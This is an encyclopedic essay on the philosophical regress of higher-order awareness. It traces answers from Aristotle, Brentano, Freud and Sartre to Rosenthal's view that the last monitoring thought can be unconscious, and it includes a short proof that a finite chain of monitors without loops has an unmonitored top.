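# The regress of higher-order monitoring and the appeal to unconscious monitoring states

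## What the regress is and the three ways to stop it

The regress of higher-order monitoring is a problem in the philosophy of mind for theories on which a mental state is conscious because the person in that state is aware of it. If this awareness is itself a mental state, it seems to need a further awareness to make it conscious, and so on without end. Philosophers have discussed versions of the problem since Aristotle. The best-known modern answer comes from David Rosenthal, a philosopher at the City University of New York, who holds that the series can stop at a state that is not itself conscious. A similar pattern appears in brains and machines wherever one process monitors another. A third process may monitor the second, but the series eventually ends with a process that no other process monitors.

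The objection is still in use. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI consciousness by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, presents it as a dilemma. If the higher-order awareness must itself be conscious, an infinite regress follows. If it need not be, it is hard to see how an unconscious thought could make anything conscious.

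### Conscious states and the awareness of them

When a driver sees a red light, her seeing is a first-order state, meaning a mental state about the world or the body. Normally she is also aware of seeing the light, but people can drive without that awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* retells an argument that the philosopher David Armstrong based on this fact. A driver deep in conversation "comes to" with no sense of having watched the road, yet she must have been seeing it, or she would have crashed. A conscious state is one that its subject is aware of being in, so her seeing was unconscious.

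A sceptic can reply that the distracted driver saw the road consciously and forgot it at once, but blindsight is harder to explain away. People with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet they do remarkably well when asked to guess whether an X or an O is there, and they can reach for objects in the blind area with 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy.

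The attentive driver's awareness of seeing the light is a higher-order state, which is a mental state about another mental state of the same person. It is second-order because seeing the light is a first-order state. If she were also aware of that awareness, she would be in a third-order state.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, starts from the transitivity principle, which says that a mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is somehow aware of having it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, distinguish two uses of "conscious" to answer the worry that the principle is circular because "aware" and "conscious" are near synonyms. In the transitive use, a person is conscious *of* something, such as a light. In the intransitive use, a mental state is conscious or not. The principle explains the intransitive use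 in terms of the transitive one. They hold that a person can be conscious of something through a state that is not itself conscious, as when an image flashes by too fast to notice but still affects what the person does next.

They also require the awareness to seem direct to the person who has it. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that she is jealous becomes aware of her jealousy, but the jealousy may stay unconscious. Similarly, a passenger who tells the distracted driver "you must have seen that light, you braked" does not make the driver's perception of the light conscious.

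### The premises and the exits

Four claims, each of which has had its defenders, produce the regress:

- Universality: every mental state is conscious.
- Transitivity: a mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of being in it.
- Distinctness: the awareness of a mental state is another mental state, distinct from it.
- Finitude: a mind is in only finitely many states at once.

The driver's seeing of the red light is a mental state, A, so by Universality it is conscious. By Transitivity, she is aware of A, and by Distinctness this awareness is another state, B, perhaps a thought that she is seeing a red light. But B is also a mental state, so it is conscious, and she must be in a state C, a thought that she is having the thought B. The same reasoning applies to C and every state after it, so the driver would have to be in infinitely many mental states. Finitude rules this out,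 so at least one of the four claims is false.

Distinctness must be read a little more strongly than it is worded. Each new awareness must differ from every earlier state in the series, not just from the state it is about. Otherwise B and C could be about each other, and all four claims could be true of a mind with three states. Silins (2026) raises the possibility of such circles of awareness in a footnote in *The Lamp that Illuminates Itself*, but almost nobody has developed the idea.

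Universality is a stronger claim than the argument requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* notes that Descartes held it, and according to Rosenthal it was the common view until the late nineteenth century. Few philosophers accept it now. The regress still arises on the narrower claim that an awareness can make a state conscious only if the awareness is conscious too. The dilemma that Chandaria and colleagues describe rests on this narrower claim.

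Rosenthal gives up both Universality and the narrower claim. The driver's thought B makes her seeing conscious, but B itself is unconscious, and C need not occur. If she turns her attention inward and notices that she is aware of the light, then C does occur and makes B conscious, but C is itself unconscious, so the series ends there. Not everyone who accepts the transitivity principle can give this reply. Stoljar (2018), in *The Regress Objection to Reflexive Theories of Consciousness*, separates a cognitive version of the view from a phenomenal one, and argues that the cognitive version may escape the regress while the phenomenal version does not. The premises would lead one to expect this, since awareness that is a kind of thought may well be unconscious, whereas awareness that has to be felt is already conscious.

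Others give up Distinctness. On their view, the driver's seeing of the light is also an awareness of that seeing, so no second state is needed. The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti compared awareness to a lamp that lights up itself along with the room, and recent philosophers have developed similar theories of self-representing states.

One can also give up Finitude and accept that the series is infinite. The fewest philosophers have chosen this option, though Silins considers it open.

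Rejecting Transitivity prevents the regress from starting at all. Global workspace theorists, for example, hold that a state is conscious when its content is available to many processes across the mind, whether or not the person is aware of the state.

Defenders of self-aware states have often used the regress to argue for their view. Silins, who shares the view, thinks the argument is "far from decisive". Even if the regress shows that not every conscious state gets its awareness from a separate state, it follows only that *some* states are aware of themselves. The driver's seeing might still need a separate thought, and only that thought might be self-aware. Silins compares the old argument that some beliefs must be justified without support from other beliefs, which doesn't show that all beliefs are justified that way. Dharmakīrti had already argued that cognitions don't differ in this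 respect, so if one is self-aware, all are. Silins answers that a stopping point would be arbitrary if it varied, say from level two on one occasion to level ninety on another, but a fixed one need not be. This seems logically right, but it leaves open why a thought about seeing should be self-aware when the seeing is not.

### When an infinite regress is harmless

An infinite series is not by itself an objection to a theory. *Infinite Regress Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, which is a new number, so there are infinitely many numbers, and few people object to this. Similarly, if every event has an earlier event as its cause, there have been infinitely many events. This is a problem, because there is good evidence that time began a finite time ago and some reason to think that it does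 not divide into ever shorter stretches. The two cases differ in what people already know about the things in the series.

Mental states take time and brain tissue, which are limited, so no one can have infinitely many of them. Counting dispositions would avoid this limit, but it would not satisfy Transitivity, which requires awareness. Someone who has never considered the matter is disposed to agree that seven is less than eight, less than nine, and so on forever, and none of these dispositions needs extra time or brain tissue. Weisberg and Rosenthal point out, against a theory that relies on dispositions to be aware, that being disposed to see a thing is not seeing it. By the same reasoning, a driver who is merely disposed to be aware of B is not yet aware of B.

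A regress can also be vicious because it leaves something unexplained, a problem that would remain even in an infinite mind. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. We can explain where each person got the sugar, but not why there is any sugar in the series at all, since Anne gains a bag and nobody loses one. The philosopher Ricki Bliss concludes from such cases that a regress can be harmless as an explanation of each member but vicious as an explanation of the whole. A theory of consciousness is supposed to explain why any state is conscious at all, and it fails to do this if each awareness gets its consciousness from the next.

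But consciousness need not work like borrowed sugar. On Rosenthal's account, B makes the driver's seeing conscious without being conscious itself, so B doesn't need to get consciousness from another state. Silins reverses the explanation, so that the driver is aware of her seeing *because* the seeing is conscious. An infinite series built in that direction would have a first member, like the counting numbers, and each later member would follow from the one before. It would still contain too many states for a human brain, but it would not leave consciousness unexplained in the way that endless borrowing leaves the sugar unexplained.

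### Why a finite chain without loops has an unmonitored end

All this rests on a small result about any system whose parts monitor other parts, whether or not the system is conscious. One process monitors another in the same system if it tracks how the other is going.

Suppose the system has a finite number of states, and no chain of monitoring leads back to its start. Then, if the system monitors anything, it contains a monitor that nothing in the system monitors.

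To prove it, pick any state that has a monitor and call it x₁. Let x₂ be a monitor of x₁, x₃ a monitor of x₂, and so on for as long as there is a next monitor. No state appears twice in this list, because if xᵢ and some later xⱼ were the same state, the states from xᵢ to xⱼ would form a chain that returned to its start, and there are none. Since there are only *n* states, the list must end. Its last state has no monitor, and because x₁ has one, the last state is itself a monitor.

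Of the driver's three states, B monitors A and C monitors B. Nothing monitors C, because if any of the three did, there would be a loop. If A monitored C, the loop would include all three states. If B monitored C, it would include B and C, and if C monitored itself, it would include only C.

Now suppose B monitors C as well as A, which creates a loop. B monitors A, C monitors B, and B monitors C, so all three states have a monitor. The list now runs A, B, C, B, C and so on without end, even though the system is still finite. The proof no longer applies because repeats are no longer ruled out. A system with a loop can still have an unmonitored part. If a fourth state D monitored A and nothing monitored D, then D would be an unmonitored top despite the loop between B and C.

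The result also applies only to one system at one moment. A new state could monitor C a second later, and would then replace C as the unmonitored state at the top. An observer outside the system can monitor any part of it.

The computer scientists Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, try to reach a similar conclusion without banning loops. They represent an agent's processes as points, with an arrow from each process to any process it is aware of, and assume that every process uses at least some minimum amount of the agent's limited resources. If a process has no incoming arrow, the agent is unaware of it, which proves the claim. If every process has one, they treat a connected group of processes as one large process and appeal to their proposition that no process can be aware of itself, since it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on to infinity.

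A finite system in which every process has an observer must contain a loop, as shown above, so the second half of Brcic and Yampolskiy's proof deals only with systems that have loops. That half depends entirely on the proposition about self-awareness, which is open to doubt. They describe awareness as a model simpler than the process it models. A process could then have a rough model of itself that left out most of the detail, including the modelling, and no infinite series would follow. They offer the proof as a sketch and leave open whether loops of awareness are possible.

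### Being aware of a state and checking it

People easily confuse the question of what makes the driver's seeing conscious with the question of what would catch a mistake in her monitoring of it, because both lead to a series of states about states.

Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean monitoring, judging and regulating one's own cognition. The driver does this if she asks herself how sure she is that the light was red and not amber. Rosenthal denies that the higher-order awareness in his theory is metacognition. First, a person can be aware of a state without being able to assess it, as when the driver knows that she sees red but has no idea how reliable her eyes are at dusk. Second, a person can monitor states she is unaware of. His example is someone who stops thinking about an unsolved problem and later finds that the answer suddenly occurs to her. He argues that unconscious thinking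 must have led to the answer, and that something must have monitored its steps for relevance while she was unaware of them.

The example suggests unconscious monitoring, but we only infer the monitoring from the outcome. The unconscious thinking may have just run until it hit on an answer. Laboratory behaviour provides better support. *Metacognition*, a 2012 review, cites evidence that people adjust what they do after an error even when they do not report noticing one.

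Other researchers see a closer connection. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2019) presents a model of how people report on their own awareness, and on a stronger reading of the model, awareness and such reports depend on the same brain mechanisms. That may be true, but the two questions would still be separate, because one mechanism can do two jobs and do one of them badly. The distinction also matters for machines. Chandaria and colleagues write that engineers who build AI systems that audit their own internal states, "a kind of *metacognition*", are in effect building a higher-order thought mechanism. If Rosenthal is right, that does not follow, since a system could audit its states without being aware of them in the sense his theory requires.

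An answer to one regress may therefore not answer the other. Rosenthal can let the series of awareness stop at an unconscious thought because, on his theory, the thought can make another state conscious without being conscious itself. The driver at the light needs nothing more to see it consciously. But an unconscious thought can be wrong. Rosenthal himself cites change blindness, in which people look at an object, miss a large change in it and are aware of seeing it as it was before, although their visual system has registered the change. If the last monitor in the series makes an error like that, there is no higher monitor to detect it. Making the last state aware of itself does not obviously help, since it may represent itself wrongly.

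## From Aristotle to Sartre: the regress before cognitive science

### Aristotle on perceiving that we see

In *De Anima* (*On the Soul*, about 350 BC), Aristotle starts from the fact that when people see or hear, they are aware of doing so. He takes this awareness to be a kind of perception and asks which sense it belongs to. Either sight perceives that we see, or another sense does. He gives two arguments against the second option. Textor, in *Brentano on Consciousness*, calls them the duplication argument and the regress argument.

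The duplication argument starts from the premise that seeing is always the seeing of some colour. If a sense other than sight perceived a woman's seeing of red, it would therefore have to perceive red too. Colour would then be the object of two senses. This is awkward for Aristotle, who tells the senses apart by their objects, with colour belonging to sight and sound to hearing.

The regress argument supposes that there is another sense all the same. If it takes a second sense to perceive the seeing, it should take a third to perceive the second's activity. Either this goes on without end, or some sense perceives itself. But if some sense has to perceive itself, Aristotle concludes, we may as well say that sight does, and the extra senses are unnecessary.

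Aristotle leaves out the possibility that the series could stop at a sense whose activity nobody perceives. He can ignore this only if he assumes that we perceive the activity of every sense we use, which is the claim of Universality limited to perception. His last step appeals to economy, and one could answer it as Silins answers Dharmakīrti, by saying that a series might always stop at the second level, and for a good reason.

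Aristotle then raises a difficulty for his own answer. What we perceive by sight is colour, so if we perceive our seeing by sight, whatever does the seeing must be coloured. He replies that "to perceive by sight" has more than one meaning. A person in an unlit room can tell by sight that it is dark, though she sees no colour. He adds that the eye is coloured in a way, because it takes on the colour of the object but not its matter. These replies allow sight to do more than see colours, but they do not explain how it perceives its own activity.

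### Series that end in an unnoticed act

Later philosophers did consider the ending that Aristotle left out. Brentano reviewed their attempts in *Psychology from an Empirical Point of View* (1874) before offering his own solution. One was Thomas Aquinas's, which Brentano summarises in a long note, available in English in Rancurello's translation, *Brentano's Empirical Psychology* (1966). Aquinas held that the eye and the ear cannot perceive their own acts, because they are bodily organs and a bodily thing never acts on itself. An inner sense perceives those acts instead. But the inner sense also has a bodily organ, so its own acts go unperceived, and the regress ends there. Brentano remarks that Aquinas could easily have added a second and a third inner sense but would have gained nothing, since a finite body has no room for infinitely many organs.

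Aquinas treated the intellect differently because he thought it was immaterial and therefore able to think about itself. On his view, it can think only one thought at a time, so a thought about a stone may be followed by a thought about that thought, and then by another. The series could go on forever, but in practice it stops, and its last thought remains unconscious. Brentano objected that on this account nobody is ever aware of what she is thinking now, only of what she thought a moment ago. Such awareness would be a kind of memory, and it would be odd to remember something one had not noticed at the time.

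Leibniz used a similar series in time to argue against John Locke, who held that nobody can perceive anything "without perceiving, that he does perceive" (quoted by Textor). Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704, is a dialogue in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. In the first chapter of Book II, Theophilus argues that we cannot reflect explicitly on all our thoughts. If a man who has a feeling must think about having it, he must then think about that thought, and then about the next one, and he will never get on to anything else. Since people do get on to other things, they must at some point have a thought without reflecting on it.

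This version of the argument does not assume a limit on how many states a mind can be in at once. Even someone who lived forever, thinking one thought at a time, would never get past the feeling he started with. But the argument depends on the word "reflect", so it shows only that some thoughts are not the objects of further explicit thoughts. A follower of Locke could accept this and say that we are aware of our thoughts in some other way, which requires no separate act and takes no time. Aristotle gave this kind of answer for sight.

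Leibniz had other reasons for believing in perceptions we are not aware of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* counts his rejection of the Cartesian doctrine that all mental states are conscious among his chief innovations. In the version of the *New Essays* published by Early Modern Texts, Theophilus describes a noise that someone perceives without attending to it. A tiny increase in the noise then makes her aware of it. He argues that if the earlier noise had not affected her mind, such a small addition would not have affected it either, and nor would the total. He concludes that she must have been perceiving the noise before she was aware of it.

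The example is weaker than it may look. Philalethes has just suggested that a sound can act on the ear without producing a perception when the mind is occupied elsewhere. If so, the steady noise may have brought the ear or the nerves close to a threshold, and the small increase may have taken them over it, without any earlier perception. The regress argument avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how hearing works.

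In the nineteenth century, the German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart wrote that when each of several presentations takes in the one before it, there must be a last one that is not itself taken in. His argument applies the result about finite chains without loops to the mind. According to Rancurello's translation, Brentano knew the passage and noted that Herbart had already accepted unconscious presentations on other grounds.

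### Brentano's tone

Brentano asks whether there is unconscious consciousness. Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Dual-Framing Theory of Consciousness*, points to a footnote where Brentano separates two senses of "unconscious", which removes the apparent contradiction. In the active sense, a person is unconscious of a thing she is not aware of; in the passive sense, the thing itself is unconscious. For Brentano every mental act is a consciousness because it is directed at some object, as hearing is directed at a tone. He is asking whether a person who hears a tone is always aware of the hearing as well. He answers that she is, so he accepts Universality.

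He considers four ways an opponent might prove that unconscious mental acts exist. The opponent could argue that some known fact must have an unconscious mental act as its cause, or that it must have one as its effect. The opponent could also try to show that a mental act can be strong while the awareness of it is so weak that it vanishes. The fourth way is to use the regress.

In Rancurello's translation, the regress begins with the simplest case, a person hearing a tone. Her hearing is a presentation of the tone, which means only that the tone appears to her. If all mental acts are conscious, she must also have a presentation of her hearing, then a presentation of that presentation, and so on without end.

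Brentano then makes the problem worse by arguing that each new presentation in the series is more complex than the last. A presentation of hearing a tone seems to include the tone, so the tone appears once in the hearing and again in the awareness of the hearing. A third presentation, of that awareness, includes both the tone and the hearing again. This makes six appearances in all: three of the tone, two of the hearing and one of the awareness of hearing. A series of *n* presentations contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 appearances, which is 55 for a series of ten.

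Brentano first examines a solution that he attributes to Alexander Bain and, less certainly, to John Stuart Mill. On this view the tone and the hearing are the same thing under two names, so to be aware of the tone is already to be aware of the hearing. Brentano thinks that anyone who attends to her own experience can tell that what she hears is different from her hearing it. He adds that the proposal would not help with memory. When someone remembers a tone she heard yesterday, yesterday's hearing is plainly not the same thing as today's remembering, so if she is aware of the remembering, the regress starts again.

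In his own solution, hearing a tone and being aware of hearing it are a single act with two objects. The act is directed mainly at the tone, its *primary object*, but also at itself, its *secondary object*. Kriegel compares this to the morning star and the evening star, which are one planet under two descriptions. One can describe the act as an awareness of the tone or, equally accurately, as an awareness of an awareness of the tone.

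The two objects, the tone and the hearing of it, are present at the same time, but the hearing depends on the tone. According to Brentano, it is at least conceivable that someone could have a presentation of a tone without a presentation of hearing it, whereas a presentation of hearing the tone without a presentation of the tone would be a contradiction.

The next question is whether she is also aware of her awareness of hearing. Brentano expects most people to say yes, and then to hesitate when they learn that this would require a threefold consciousness, "like three boxes, one inside the other", in Textor's translation. He replies that no third consciousness is needed, because the act that has the tone as its primary object has the whole of itself as its secondary object, including its being directed at itself. Fisette reports in *Consciousness and Intentionality in Anton Marty's Lecture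 on Descriptive Psychology* that Brentano's follower Anton Marty said the series ends with its second term. In the terms of the result about monitoring, Brentano has introduced a loop of length one, so there need not be an unmonitored state at the top. Some German-language critics reply that the regress returns inside the single act. Textor and a writer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discuss this objection, and modern defenders of Brentano have tried to answer it.

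### Is there really only one act?

Textor explains that Brentano had earlier argued, in an 1867 book on Aristotle's psychology, for an extra sense whose objects are our sensations. He started from a difficulty Aristotle had raised. Seeing has no colour, so we cannot perceive it by sight, and we cannot perceive it by any of the other four senses either. By 1874 Brentano had decided that the passage in *De Anima* was too clearly against an extra sense. The distinction between primary and secondary objects also removes the difficulty, since only the primary object of sight has to be coloured.

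Scholars disagree about what persuaded him. Thomasson, in *After Brentano*, reads him as treating the regress as a very good reason to avoid any theory on which one mental state makes another conscious. Textor doubts this. In Brentano's text, he points out, the regress is an obstacle to the view that all mental acts are conscious, and the single act is how Brentano gets round it. A way round an obstacle is not yet a reason to think that the obstacle has been avoided in fact. For that, Textor argues, Brentano relies on a version of Aristotle's duplication argument:

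- Suppose that the awareness of hearing a tone is a separate act from the hearing.
- The awareness of hearing presents the tone as well as the hearing.
- The tone would then be present to the hearer twice, once in each act.
- But she hears it only once.
- So the awareness and the hearing are one act.

Textor locates the weak point in the second step. Brentano thought it obvious, but his opponents can say that the awareness gives access only to the hearing, not to the note. They can also accept the step and question how much follows from it. If the awareness is a thought that one is hearing a high note, the note comes up twice, once as something heard and once as something thought about, but nobody would expect it to *sound* twice. The argument is therefore much stronger against an inner sense than against a separate thought, because an inner sense might be expected to present the note somewhat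 as the ear does.

Brentano also had to explain away the cases that led others to believe in unconscious perception. He usually did this by distinguishing being conscious of something from noticing it. Fisette quotes an example from Brentano's later lectures in which someone looks at the blue sky and sees a lark without noticing it. She also does not notice that she sees the lark, although she experiences seeing it. Leibniz would have said that she perceives the lark without being aware of it. Both descriptions fit everything she says and does, so the example cannot be used to decide between them. Blindsight is harder for Brentano to explain, because patients report seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field even when an experimenter asks them about it.

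Brentano had one argument meant to rule out unconscious mental acts altogether. He claimed that a presentation is always as strong as the appearance of its object. A loud tone makes for a strong hearing, and a strong hearing makes for an equally strong awareness of hearing, so the awareness can never fall to zero while the hearing continues. But the evidence for this equality comes from acts that people are aware of, and from the assumption that they perceive those acts without error. It therefore doesn't show that the equality holds for acts that nobody is aware of, if there are any. Thomasson suggests giving up the claim that every mental act is conscious and keeping the rest of Brentano's account. A blindsight patient's seeing would then lack the awareness of itself that ordinary seeing has. This is consistent with Brentano's remark that a presentation of a tone without a presentation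 of hearing is conceivable.

Brentano distinguished being aware of a mental act from observing it. He held that to observe something is to make it one's primary object, and an act can't be its own primary object. A listener can therefore observe a tone but not her present hearing of it. She can turn to the hearing a moment later in memory, when it becomes the primary object and the remembering becomes the secondary one. This view was his compromise in a dispute about psychological method between Auguste Comte, who had denied that the mind can observe itself, and most psychologists of the time, who thought it could.

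Brentano concluded that we cannot be mistaken about our hearing when we are aware of it, because he thought the awareness is part of the hearing. If it were a second act, caused by the first, we could be mistaken about the hearing as we can be about a distant tower we see. Thomasson defends a limited version of this view, on which the awareness might be infallible about what an experience is like for the person having it, but not about what caused the experience or what it will lead her to do. Many philosophers define beliefs and desires partly by such causes and effects. On this version, a listener may be certain that it seems to her as if she hears a tone, and still be wrong about whether her ears are working.

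### Freud's censor

As a student in Vienna, Sigmund Freud attended Brentano's seminars. He came to hold the opposite view of the unconscious, and his account of it includes a monitor. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) he describes two agencies in the mind. One produces a wish, and the other subjects the wish to a *censorship* that lets it into consciousness only in disguise, if at all. In his *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis* (1916–17) he compares the unconscious to a large entrance hall full of impulses, next to a smaller drawing room where consciousness resides. A watchman at the door between them examines each impulse and represses some by turning them away. An impulse that gets past him is not yet conscious, but it may become so if it catches the eye of consciousness in the second room.

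The censor is a monitor, and the person is not aware of its work. Freud made this explicit in *The Ego and the Id* (1923). He observed that patients in analysis break off or change the subject when their associations come near what they have repressed, often without knowing that they are resisting. He inferred that the part of the mind that does the repressing is itself partly unconscious.

In his 1915 essay *The Unconscious*, Freud takes up the phrase that Brentano had used, "unconscious consciousness". He starts from the point that nobody observes another person's consciousness; we infer it from what the person says and does. He proposes that we treat our own unexplained acts in the same way, as if they belonged to somebody else. Taken literally, this would imply a second consciousness inside each of us that we had failed to notice.

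Freud gives three reasons against inferring a second consciousness. First, a consciousness that its own possessor knows nothing about lacks the most important feature of consciousness, and people who reject unconscious mental states are unlikely to prefer an unconscious consciousness. Second, the hidden processes that analysis reveals seem largely independent of one another, so there would have to be a third consciousness, a fourth, and perhaps an unlimited series, all unknown to each other. Third, some of these processes have features that seem alien to consciousness as we know it. He concludes that we should instead infer mental acts that lack consciousness.

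Freud and Brentano therefore agreed that an unconscious consciousness, understood as a hidden subject, makes no sense, but they disagreed about whether a mental act has to be conscious. Freud's unlimited series also differs from the regress. Its consciousnesses would exist side by side, with none aware of another, whereas each member of the regress exists to be aware of the one before it.

### Sartre's two objections

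Jean-Paul Sartre attacked the psychoanalytic idea of a censor in the chapter of *Being and Nothingness* (1943) on bad faith, his term for lying to oneself. Self-deception looks impossible if the deceiver and the deceived are the same person, since the deceiver has to know the truth that the deceived does not. Psychoanalysis seems to solve this problem by dividing the mind, with the censor standing between the repressed impulse and the conscious self.

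Sartre replies that the division only moves the problem. The censor lets through hunger, thirst and some sexual impulses, but holds back others. To choose between them, he argues, it must know what it is repressing. It must also grasp the impulse as something *to be* repressed, which requires at least some awareness of what it is doing. He also points to the patient's resistance. The conscious self cannot be what resists, because it doesn't know what the analyst is getting close to. The repressed impulse cannot be what resists either, because it is trying to come out. Only the censor could recognise that a question is approaching the truth. For Sartre, all knowing involves consciousness of knowing, so the censor would have to be conscious of the impulse in order not to be conscious of it. This is the self-deception that the theory was supposed to explain.

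Sartre's other objection, in the introduction to the book, targets any theory on which being conscious of one's own consciousness means knowing it. On such a theory, a conscious state is known through another state, and we can ask whether that other state is itself known. Either the series continues forever, which Sartre considers absurd, or it ends in a state that is not known. If it ends that way, he claims, the whole series is unknown too.

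Sartre concludes that our basic consciousness of ourselves is not a form of knowledge. In his example, a man counting his cigarettes is thinking about the cigarettes and how many there are, not about himself. Yet if someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre infers that the man was conscious of counting all along, without making it an object of knowledge. This is close to Brentano's account of the secondary object, except that Sartre refuses to call the counting an object of any kind.

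### Whether an unknown last term makes the whole series unknown

Suppose a series has three states, where A is a woman's hearing of a tone, B is her awareness of A, and C is her awareness of B. She is not aware of C. If a state is "known" when its subject is aware of it, then B makes A known, C makes B known, and only C is unknown. On this reading Sartre's claim is false, and adding more states would only increase the number of known ones.

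His conclusion does follow from the stricter rule that a state is known only if the state that is aware of it is also known. C is unknown, so B is unknown, and therefore so is A. The same reasoning applies to a series of any finite length, so adding more levels of awareness would not make A known.

The stricter rule, however, amounts to the claim that only a conscious awareness can make a state conscious. Rosenthal rejects that claim, so he has no reason to accept the conclusion. Sartre's objection clarifies where the two sides disagree, but it gives no independent reason to prefer either.

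The rule alone would not support Sartre's alternative either. Suppose we strengthen it so that a state is known if *and only if* some known state is aware of it. An infinite series satisfies this rule if every state is known, but also if none is. A state that is aware of itself likewise satisfies it whether or not the state is known. So a loop avoids an unknown last term that would make every other state unknown, but it doesn't make any state known. Sartre has to add that consciousness of self is of a different kind from knowledge, and his case for this rests on examples such as the man counting cigarettes. The man's quick answer is some evidence for it, but we would also expect a quick answer if the question itself had prompted him to become aware of what he was doing.

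The rule is attractive because in many ordinary cases information is useless if nobody looks at it. If one camera films a warehouse at night, a second camera films the first, and nobody watches either recording, we would naturally say that nobody knows what happened in the warehouse, because no person has seen the footage. But a guard who watches the first camera's picture learns what is happening there, even if nobody is watching her. The disagreement is about whether an unconscious awareness is more like the guard or more like the unwatched footage.

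Leaving the top state unmonitored does affect whether the woman can tell how reliable her knowledge of the state below it is. Suppose that B is right 95 times in 100 about whether she is hearing a tone. B is just as reliable if nothing monitors it, so her knowledge of A is no worse. But without a further monitor or some other check, she can't find out that the figure is 95 or pick out the five mistakes.

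An opaque censor has a more serious effect, because it selects which thoughts reach consciousness. Freud compared the censorship of dreams to a newspaper with blank spaces where the censor has removed the text. If the printer closed up the gaps, a reader could still understand every article that remained, but she would be wrong about what there was to report. Similarly, a person with a hidden censor may be fully aware of each thought that reaches her, so the censor's opacity does not make those thoughts unconscious. But she may still be badly mistaken about her own motives, since she takes the thoughts that got through for all the thoughts she has.

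### Breaking the monitor into simpler parts

Philosophers dealing with a more general worry provided an answer to Sartre's argument about the censor's knowledge. Psychological theories often explain what a person can do by putting something inside her that can do it, such as an inner eye that looks at mental images or an inner reader that understands messages from the senses. Philosophers call this a *homunculus*, or little man. If the inner reader understands the way the person does, it needs an inner reader of its own, and the theory hasn't explained understanding.

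Daniel Dennett replied in *Brainstorms* (1978) that a homunculus is a problem only if it has all the abilities it is supposed to explain. A theorist may begin with a clever homunculus if she then replaces it with a team of less clever ones, each doing part of the job. She breaks these down in the same way until she reaches parts that only have to answer yes or no, which a simple machine can do. William Lycan developed the idea in *Consciousness* (1987), picturing the mind as a large organisation with departments inside departments. He stressed that there are many levels between the person and the nerve cells, with no single point at which psychology stops and mere mechanism begins.

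This series ends because each step leads to something simpler. If we rate each part's ability with a whole number, and every part has a lower rating than the one it helps to explain, then a part rated 20 can have at most 20 steps below it before the rating reaches zero. Brentano's series of presentations instead grew more complex at each step, since each member had to include all the earlier ones and one more.

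We can try this on the censor. Suppose that one part of the mind compares each thought on its way to consciousness with a store of things that have distressed the person. A second part adds up the matches to give a score, and a third blocks the thought if the score is above a limit. None of these parts has a concept of repression. Yet hunger gets through because it matches little in the store, and a disguised wish gets through because the disguise has removed some of the matches. If the limit rises during sleep, more will get through in dreams. As the analyst's questions come closer to the repressed wish, the thoughts they bring up will score higher, so the patient will block more of them and change the subject. Sartre inferred from these same facts that the censor must be aware of what it is doing.

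This sketch shows that a system can select between impulses without being aware of selecting, but it is not evidence that people have a censor. The immune system is a real example. It attacks some cells and spares others, and some microbes get past it in disguise, yet no one supposes that it knows what it is doing.

Part of Sartre's objection still holds. Besides blocking thoughts, patients invent plausible new excuses to fit questions they have never heard before, and a list of matches with a limit cannot do that. A defender of decomposition will say that inventing excuses can also be broken into simpler abilities, which may well be true, but somebody has to show how. Decomposition also creates a problem for Freud, because the simpler the parts are, the less natural it is to say that the censor is *deceiving* the person, and the more it looks like an ordinary filter that happens to keep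 her from learning something.

The reply also does not resolve the series of knowers. Dennett and Lycan show how a chain of explanations can end in parts that understand nothing, but this does not settle whether a chain of *awareness* can end in a state that nobody is aware of. Learning that the last state consists of simple parts will not persuade someone who accepts Sartre's stricter rule.

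## Rosenthal's reply: the last higher-order thought is not conscious (1968–1997)

### Armstrong's scanner

David Armstrong, the Australian philosopher who described the distracted driver, proposed in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) that consciousness is one part of the brain scanning another. When the driver "comes to", a second process starts to scan what her visual system is doing, and she becomes aware of seeing the road. Weisberg and Rosenthal explain that this view models inner awareness on perception, so that a person scans her own experience much as she scans her surroundings.

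Armstrong thought that a mental state could no more be aware of itself than a man could eat himself up, so the scanner had to be distinct from what it scanned. Another process might scan the scanner, but the mind has a limited capacity, so the series must end with a scanner that nothing scans. There is nothing special about this last scanner, since one can always imagine a further process that scans it and is itself unscanned. Armstrong's reasoning rules out a process that scans itself, but not two processes that scan each other.

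### What the higher-order thought is about

Rosenthal replaced the scan with a higher-order thought. He set out the theory in *Two concepts of consciousness* (1986) and developed it in *A Theory of Consciousness* (1997), which a Brazilian journal published in Portuguese as *Uma teoria da consciência* (2017). Armstrong, Dennett and others had appealed to higher-order states to explain introspection, in which a person deliberately attends to her own mind. Rosenthal pointed out that introspection is fairly rare, and he used higher-order states to explain ordinary consciousness instead. For example, a driver who consciously sees a red light is usually thinking about the traffic, not about her seeing.

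On Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious if and only if it is accompanied by a suitable thought about it. The driver's perception of the red light (A) is conscious if she also has a thought (B) that she is seeing red.

B has to be a thought that she herself is in that state. Suppose she notices a driver in a shop window and thinks "that woman has seen the light", without realising that she is looking at her own reflection. Her thought is about her own seeing, but it does not make the seeing conscious. Rosenthal argues that thinking about oneself as oneself requires so little that an infant or a dog could do it. A creature needs only enough of a concept of itself to tell itself apart from other things. It can pick out a sensation by its place in the visual field, as people pick out objects by where they appear, and it does not need language.

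B must also be an assertion. Wondering whether one is jealous, or hoping that one is not, does not make one's jealousy conscious.

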